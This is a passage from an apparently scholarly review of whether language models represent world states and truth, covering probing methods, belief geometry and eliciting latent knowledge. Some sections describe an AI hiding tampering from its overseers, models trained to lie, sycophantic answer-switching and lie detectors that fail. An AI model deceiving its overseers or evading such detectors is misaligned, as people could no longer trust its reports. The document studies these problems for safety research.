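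Theory gives a reason to expect a model to represent those distinctions, because they can matter for later tokens. The argument is rigorous for recurrent networks, which must carry all their information about earlier tokens forward in one state. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so it could in principle work out the distinctions again when it needs them. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the geometry, which is an experimental finding about what training produces. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out the belief updates.

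Scale is another difficulty. Ten independent two-state processes have 1,024 joint states, so a full belief about them takes 1,023 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn the smaller, separate beliefs, each in its own orthogonal subspace, even when they have room for the full one. When the process can't be split exactly, they still learn an approximate split first, then gradually recover the lost detail. A partly trained network can therefore represent parts of the world as independent when they aren't.

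Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote text while being steered along one of eight feature directions at a time, moving step by step around a ring. A small transformer trained on the text learned to track the active direction, which a probe identified 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. But a control network whose training text jumped between the eight directions in no particular order reached 52% on the same documents, so most of the first network's success came from recognising the directions, and little from knowing how they followed one another. Still, of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true one fitted the first network's average activations best, while it did not fit unusually well in the controls.

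In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for belief states without knowing what its hidden states might be. Only one of 13 candidate groups of features showed signs of a belief state in both prediction and intervention tests. Even in that group, the advantage in prediction vanished for intermediate mixtures, where a graded belief should help most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

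### When the next step needs less than the world state

Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, separate the world from the prediction task more cleanly. A walker moves on a grid for 20 steps and must end at a set place, and the network sees only its moves (left, right, up or down). The walker's position and the time are enough to predict its whole future, but predicting only the next step takes less information. In the simplest version, where the walker must return to its starting point, the next step depends on the remaining distance relative to the remaining time. By their formula, a walker 5 squares to the right of the start with 15 steps remaining and a walker 4 squares to the right with 12 steps remaining both have a 4/9 chance of moving left, 2/9 each of moving up or down, and 1/9 of moving right. A network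 trained to predict the next step could therefore merge the two cases without making its predictions of that step worse.

The transformers predicted as well as possible and did not merge them. Just after the first attention step, their activations consisted almost entirely of the average horizontal and vertical displacement per step and a measure of time. In a version with obstacles, the transformers also kept three positions distinct even though their next-step chances are identical. Brenner and colleagues found that each move writes a vector, with opposite moves pointing in opposite directions, and attention averages the vectors over the walk so far. Later processing turns the result into next-step chances. The early representation was nearly the same in well-trained networks for different versions of the task, while the later one varied much more.

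Brenner and colleagues also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Linear probes could read the same coordinates from them, but the coordinates were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. Two networks can therefore behave identically while only one has anything that looks like a map. Brenner and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily attention computes averages, which gives a transformer the position with almost no extra work.

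The map is modest by Li and colleagues' standards. Horizontal position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, which a linear function could compute from the list of moves, as with the tic-tac-toe board. It is more impressive that the transformer discarded the order of the moves, which doesn't affect the walker's future.

### Which variables a network will learn

All these results take the hidden variables as given. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when a network will learn the variables that generated its data. Fitting the data isn't enough to ensure this. If two hidden quantities are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the pair by any angle gives two new quantities with the same distribution, so you can't tell from any amount of data which pair generated it.

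They solve this by assuming that networks prefer simple solutions. They treat every hidden variable as a bit with value 1 or −1, so that any function of the bits can be written as a sum of products, and they measure complexity by degree, the number of variables in the largest product. For a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than building a representation first, but when many tasks share a representation, building it can reduce the total complexity.

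Which representation is simplest depends on the tasks. Suppose the true bits are z₁ and z₂, and a rival representation stores z₁ and the product z₁z₂. Both hold the same information. The task "output z₂" has degree 1 in the true bits and degree 2 in the rival representation, while "output z₁z₂" has degree 2 in the true bits and degree 1 in the rival. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the information gives the same average complexity. If tasks that are simple in the true bits are even slightly favoured, then with unlimited tasks the least complex solution recovers those bits exactly, apart from their order and signs.

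The conditions are demanding. The network must learn the least complex solution, and some tasks must require it to output a hidden bit directly, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second requirement can often be dropped. The architecture must also be able to represent simply what the theory counts as simple. Standard ReLU networks, for example, approximate a curve such as x² with straight pieces, so they fit it well within the training range but poorly outside it. Replacing half the ReLUs with functions that square their input or return it unchanged improved the predictions outside that range.

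The result depends mostly on the assumption about tasks. In the proof, z₁ and z₂ count as the true variables only because the training tasks tend to be simple in them. If the tasks had tended to be simple in z₁ and z₁z₂ instead, the same theorem would imply that the network learns those. A network trained to predict text could therefore learn whatever variables make text simple to predict, which may not be the ones in a physics book or on a street map.

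## Reading the world state out of activations with probes

Nobody can list a network's variables by looking at it, so researchers usually start with a property they can already name, such as latitude, and test whether a probe can read it from the activations. This method has produced some of the best-known evidence for world-models in language models, though researchers have long argued about how much a good probe score means.

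### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to read a town's latitude from a language model. As in the taxi example, we pair saved activations with the true answers, here using the vector at the last token of each of a few thousand place names. A linear probe predicts the latitude as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Write A for the table of activations (one row per town), Y for the true latitudes and W for the weights. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the W that makes

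‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength depends on λ. The solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix.

If each activation is a single number a, this reduces to w = Σay / (Σa² + λ). Take three invented towns with activations −2, 0 and 2 and latitudes of −11, 1 and 10 degrees relative to the average. With λ = 2, the weight is 42 / (8 + 2) = 4.2. Two towns that the probe never saw have activations 1 and −1, so it predicts 4.2 and −4.2. If their true values are 5 and −3, the squared errors add up to 2.08. The usual score is

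R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average),

which here is 1 − 2.08/32, or about 0.94. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

Only the probe's score on towns it wasn't trained on counts. The activation vectors in Meta's Llama-2 models have 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates, depending on the model's size. With one weight for each coordinate, a probe could fit a few thousand training towns perfectly even if their latitudes had been shuffled.

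### When the probe or the input does the work

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't rule out memorisation if the same items appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem using probes trained on ELMo, an older language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorising each word's usual tag.

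A control task measures how well a probe can memorise. Each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "table" might always be tag 17. Nothing in the network can correspond to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe is far better at memorising, its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

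Another check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on them reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's own second layer. The probe on the random layers had lower selectivity (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training ELMo's layers added almost nothing.

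Selectivity is a useful warning sign that a probe may be memorising, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much of the accuracy is due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorising in a way that language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

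Control tasks also can't settle questions about geography. Each place name occurs only once in the data, so a probe can't predict random coordinates for an unseen town, and almost any geographical probe would look selective. The more serious worry is that the input may already contain the information the probe finds. A third check therefore runs the same probe on the input, or on the embedding table, which holds the fixed vector that the network looks up for each token before its first layer.

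Probes read a location's grid cell far better from small transformers trained on paths through the streets of London, Manhattan and Boston than from untrained ones. Training on scrambled paths removed nearly all of this advantage. But when copying activations from one path into another changed the networks' predictions, roughly three quarters of the effect was already present in the embedding table. Training had given each location a fixed vector that reflected its neighbours, and the layers above added much less to the effect.

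### Place and time in Llama-2

The best-known probing result of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran Llama-2 models on six sets of names, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. These are the scores on held-out names for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

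| Names | Number | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

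The nonlinear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones, so the information the probes recover is available linearly. The fit improved through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. Prompting the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit noticeably worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw the main weakness in their own evidence. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, such as "in France", but no map. A probe could weight each country's feature by that country's latitude and put every town at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the labels.

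To test this, they left out one country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but in the wrong absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned geographical features, and concede that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result. They conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", not a causal model that could be run forward.

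### How much geography the words already carry

Williams's worry about word usage applies here. Places in the same region share languages, foods and weather, so people write about them in similar words. To measure this effect, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it, without a transformer. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with the 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for the smallest Llama-2 model. For year of death, it gave 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79.

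These scores often depend on mundane words. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places are closer to "dengue".

Averaged word vectors are identical for two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which is about one known place or person. These scored 0.79 on both coordinates, level with the language model Pythia-2.8B and 0.11 below Llama-2-7B. On year of death they scored 0.80, about the same as Llama-2. The comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because each is already matched to the right place or person and they were trained on Wikipedia, which also supplied the names. Still, the results show that a high score doesn't require any processing in context.

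Llama-2's remaining advantage comes mostly from getting the country right. Guessing the average location of places in the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That beats Llama-2, so a probe could in principle reach an R² of 0.88 without any detail below the level of countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average.

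However, Barenholtz also found that Llama-2's activations hold some geography finer than country. He removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its overall R² was about zero, as expected, but its predictions correlated with latitude within countries at 0.55, higher than the original probe's. The original probe had mostly missed this finer geography, presumably because getting countries right improved its fit more.

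Why should word statistics contain a map in the first place? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ for how often words i and j appear near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ),

where C depends only on the distance dᵢⱼ between the two places or dates. Word-vector methods choose vectors whose dot products approximate log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), so the dot products also depend only on distance.

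For the months, this produces a circle. If month m is at (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the dot product of two months is about 0.87 if they are neighbours, 0 if they are three months apart and −1 if they are six months apart, wherever in the year they fall. Years and places don't wrap around. The main components of their vectors vary smoothly with position, so a linear probe can recover the coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models too. The circle remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

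This makes the contrast between "mere statistics" and "a model of the world" less sharp than it sounds. The statistics reflect geography because people tend to mention nearby places together, so a compressed record of them is already a rough map. It is still an open question whether the network uses it as one.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can acquire spatial structure beyond such associations. It compares models tuned on coordinates written as text next to descriptions of places with models that received the coordinates only as continuous encodings. Location could be decoded at least as well from the second group, whereas the first should have had the advantage if pairing text with coordinates were all that mattered. But both groups had coordinates in their tuning data, so the result provides little evidence about what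 models learn from ordinary text.

### The whole world state, or the part the task needs

A town's latitude is fixed, but a world state can change from one sentence to the next, and a network might track only some of it. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, compare two ways of tracking objects in boxes. A record of where each object is can be used to answer many questions, including what will happen if someone moves the key to Box C. A count of the objects in each box is enough for a counting task but not for answering that question.

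One planning task tests how detailed a description of the world state language models keep. The text describes a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement, and the model must write the moves that produce that arrangement. Probes, which are small two-layer networks, then read the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts its next action. The most detailed description of the state is enough to predict the effect of any action. A less detailed one preserves only how good each action is in the long run, and the least detailed preserves only the best next action. Probe scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect recovery.

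Llama-2-13B solved about 3% of the problems when given only two worked examples, and 88% after fine-tuning. Probes on the fine-tuned model scored 97.5 for the agent's own location, 90.9 for the contents of the nearest container and 91.7 for the direction of the next object to handle. They scored only 7.8 for the contents of all the containers and 18.0 for the containers' names. Colour was irrelevant in the original task, and a probe for the colours of nearby objects scored 0. In a version where the agent had to paint things, that score rose to 37.7.

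Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the models favour what serves the goal over a general model of the world. But the rest of the state was missing only from the last token. When the probes read the vectors at the words for the objects, they recovered the containers' contents with a score of 95.7. The prompt had stated where most things were, and a transformer can look back at earlier positions, so there is little need to copy everything forward. The grid-walking transformers of Brenner and colleagues, by contrast, kept more information than their next step required. A failed probe at one position is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost the information.

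A probe's success can also be ambiguous. A person can work out most of an Othello board from the list of legal moves. Finding the board in a network trained to predict legal moves therefore doesn't show whether the network has a general model of the game or a representation that serves only that task.

### Spatial relations and moving objects

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. That result alone is unsurprising, because the sentence contains the word "above", so a probe given only a list of the words would do just as well.

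Their more interesting claim is that the relations form a space in which "above" and "below" are opposite directions and "above and left" is roughly the sum of "above" and "left". After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the sums matched the directions for the combined relations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. In the full activation space, the average was only 0.40. The reported similarity between "above" and "below" in the reduced space is +0.98, which would mean they point almost the same way. Perhaps one of the two had its sign flipped before the comparison, but as printed the number doesn't support the claim that they are opposites.

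Entity tracking, or keeping track of where things are as a story unfolds, is a harder test because the answer changes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) recounts that early probing work reported decoding the states of objects from language models, but that most of its accuracy came from trivial cases. Drożdż and Heilbron tested behaviour instead. In their short stories, a character might put a wallet in a bag and then move it to a box. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to the character taking the wallet from the box than from the bag.

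People scored 79.3% on a matching two-choice test, with 40 seconds to read each story. Pythia models scored 53.5%, barely above chance, at 70 million parameters, reached the human level at 410 million, and scored 89.6% at 12 billion. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "gallel", or with unlikely objects such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers. That kind of explanation is much harder to rule out for cities.

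Drożdż and Heilbron note that their test can't identify the method a model uses. A shallow rule seems enough for stories like these: find the last mention of the object, then take the next container that follows "to" or "into". A model that followed this rule would pass without representing the room. Behaviour shows only that the model gets the answer, and probing shows only that some information is inside it.

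### From readable to used

An accurate linear probe that has passed the checks above shows that the information is present in a form later layers could read, because they, like the probe, begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. It doesn't show that any layer does read it. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the probe's direction may be a combination of simpler features that the model uses separately, as with the countries. They took a first step beyond probing by fixing the value of one neuron that tracked release dates while Llama-2-7B completed sentences about when a work was written. Changing the value changed the predicted date, which is evidence that the model uses that neuron, but not that it uses the whole map.

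Even a direction that the network uses might track word usage instead of geography. Like Williams, Barenholtz suggests testing this with cases where the two differ, such as a place whose described location isn't the one its name and neighbours would suggest. A text about Paris, Texas, is one example. Researchers who probe for truth face the same difficulty, because true statements also tend to be the ones people write.

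## Telling what a model takes to be true from its picture of what people say

A model trained on human text has to predict text by writers who disagree. An astronomer's paper, a horoscope column and a flat-earth forum all make claims about the sky, and to predict each one well, the model needs some record of what that kind of writer would claim. So when a probe separates true statements from false ones, it could be detecting whether the model's own information supports the statement, whether people would generally say it, or whether the character now speaking would say it. These all agree for "Paris is in France", but they differ on popular misconceptions and wherever someone in the text is lying.

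Asking a model what it believes doesn't settle whether it takes a claim to be true or only represents what people say. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the model only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favoured, which it can do without using any internal record of what is true.

### The diamond and the two reporters

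Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

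Some of those actions might make the footage look fine by putting a fake diamond on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera. The predictor could only get that footage right by representing the tampering somewhere, since the tampering produces the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such information out of a model.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers the hard cases honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

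- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor stands for the diamond's location and converts it into an answer.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

In every training case people could tell what had happened, so both reporters give the same answers and nothing in the data favours the translator. If people made any mistakes, the data favours the simulator, which reproduces them. The two reporters differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and those are the cases people wanted a reporter for.

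Better data is only a partial fix. Suppose a person secretly operates the vault, fools the other observers, and then supplies the correct labels. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter starts giving wrong answers only when the system finds a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

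Another approach is to favour the translator based on its internal workings. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so the penalty selects the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator gives different answers in situations that look identical on camera. However, a reporter could also earn that reward by randomising its answers.

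Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst cases, so their counterexamples establish that a method can fail, not that it usually would.

### When the concepts don't line up

Translation is easy if the predictor records what is at each point in space and people want to know whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places they are in.

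Suppose the predictor represents only fields and particles, and someone asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally people. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. They don't think the physics version is very likely. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which a network computes with quantities that nobody would recognise as concepts.

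They also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond". People could then predict very well what the camera will show, but they couldn't use those predictions to answer the question they care about.

A probe for "the diamond is in the room" could still fit the easy cases, by combining whatever variables happen to work there.

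### Searching for truth with logic alone

A probe trained without labels can't learn to copy its labellers, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth by its logical properties. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with each answer, so that exactly one version is true. The researcher records the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the "no" versions, to keep the probe from just detecting which word was added.

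The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. That term alone would let the probe output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so the method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

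Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so although UnifiedQA seems to output falsehoods while representing the truth internally, its answers may have worsened just because the prefix was unfamiliar input. Most of the other models they tested weren't misled.

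Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta, using plain statements and their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction step. Detecting "not" gives a low loss because only one statement in each pair contains a negation.

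A better subtraction step might fix this particular failure, but logic alone can't single out truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement x,

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the test as easily as one that tracks truth. A human simulator would also pass, as long as the simulated human doesn't contradict herself. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, which may not be true.

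### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained with labels had a similar problem. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small networks to classify statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies as true or false from a model's activations, always testing on a topic left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B. The probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on similar facts with a negation added ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%.

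Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fitted the original data just as well as truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More data can rule out some of these. But researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and those are mostly statements that nearly everybody believes, so truth and common belief coincide most closely where the labels are most reliable.

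In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to choose where to probe, and found truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures. But the direction for statements like "Paris is in France" seemed to differ from the direction for their negations. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of each type of statement separately, with no unified truth feature.

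Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose sign flips when the sentence is negated. In simplified form, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up both signals, so its reading is

(g + ps) × t,

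where g and p are the strengths of the general and the flipping signal. If g is 1 and p is 2, a true plain statement reads 3 and a true negated one reads −1. The probe is then reliably wrong about negated statements, which would explain the scores below 50%. Using the general direction, *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

The balance between the two signals changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement reads higher than every true one. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 on. On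 the negated versions they scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but did well from the middle layers on. At layer 7 the flipping signal accounted for 38% of the truth-related variation and the general signal for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and his co-authors analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general signal accounted for more than the flipping signal.

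My reading aside, the numbers fit a simple story.

In its early layers, the model represents the association between Paris and France, and "not" takes effect only later. An association between two names can therefore look like a representation of truth until the sentence is negated. Capability also seems to matter, since Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

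### New wording, new subjects and other people's expectations

Beyond negation, Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic ("(37 + 15) − 4 = 48") and counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities). Truth became readable in much later layers for these statements than for single facts, and probes transferred worse as the number of steps grew. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the truth direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks. So anyone who claims to have found "the truth direction" needs to specify the layer, the kind of task and the prompt.

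*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the worst result on rewording. A direction meant to track honesty scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions in five models, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions, even when the paraphrase only swapped some words. These models had been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, which may have created a signal tied to particular phrasings. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about near-perfect scores, but weaker evidence about ordinary models.

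*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests that bear most directly on the difference between what people say and what is true. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four but failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

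In one dataset, designed to test sycophancy, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. It then received the same question from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. That label is debatable, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model might have revised its estimate of the right answer. If so, a truth probe would be correct not to flag the switch as a lie.

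In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements. False statements were now what the user expected, so Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies. Under these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked only what the character is supposed to say should score near 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither. Ying and colleagues also cite Long and colleagues (2025), who found that when models are explicitly instructed to deceive, probes follow the instructed output rather than the facts.

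Still, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction can be fitted. It is less clear whether the model uses it. In a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along directions specific to one domain slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones (by 0.05 on a logarithmic scale), while pushing along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output, a possibility the country features also raised for maps.

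*Did You Lie?* roughly reflects the current state of lie detection. The researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed something other than what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities got sharply worse when the lying came from training. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

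### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a truth signal counts as the model's belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. This resembles the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson applied to interpreting a stranger's language. We can't work out what a speaker believes unless we assume that she is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain why a model succeeds.

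*Coherence* requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

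*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic standard. A model with a separate truth signal for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject without first finding that subject's signal.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when choosing its output. In one of their examples, the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows the model's goal, because a model that is trying to deceive also needs true beliefs.

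Current truth directions do well on accuracy and less well on coherence and uniformity, and their results on use are mixed. Millière and Buckner also judge that current methods fall short of the full standard.

A good representation of what most people believe also exposes a gap in the standards themselves. It would be accurate on settled questions, about as coherent as people are, and uniform across subjects, and a model that predicts human text would certainly use it. It would differ from the model's own view only where most people are wrong and the model has the information to do better. Herrmann and Levinstein don't rely on accuracy alone because they recognise that truth and popular belief coincide on usable data, but the other three standards don't fully remove the problem.

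### Whether there are beliefs to find

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the search for what a model takes to be true is misconceived. Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only models which words follow which, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans still track the truth in some areas because it helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. If this reply is right, language models could have beliefs, but experiments would still be needed to settle whether any do.

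Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a more positive case. They take belief to require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet all five conditions for representation drawn from the main philosophical theories: their internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise from a process of selection. But they find the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive, although models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires.

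According to interpretationism, the rival view, a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behaviour, so nobody needs to find a truth signal. Millière and Buckner place Cappelen and Dever (2025) close to this position. Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people ordinarily and literally describe chatbots as answering questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the description also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to the chatbot.

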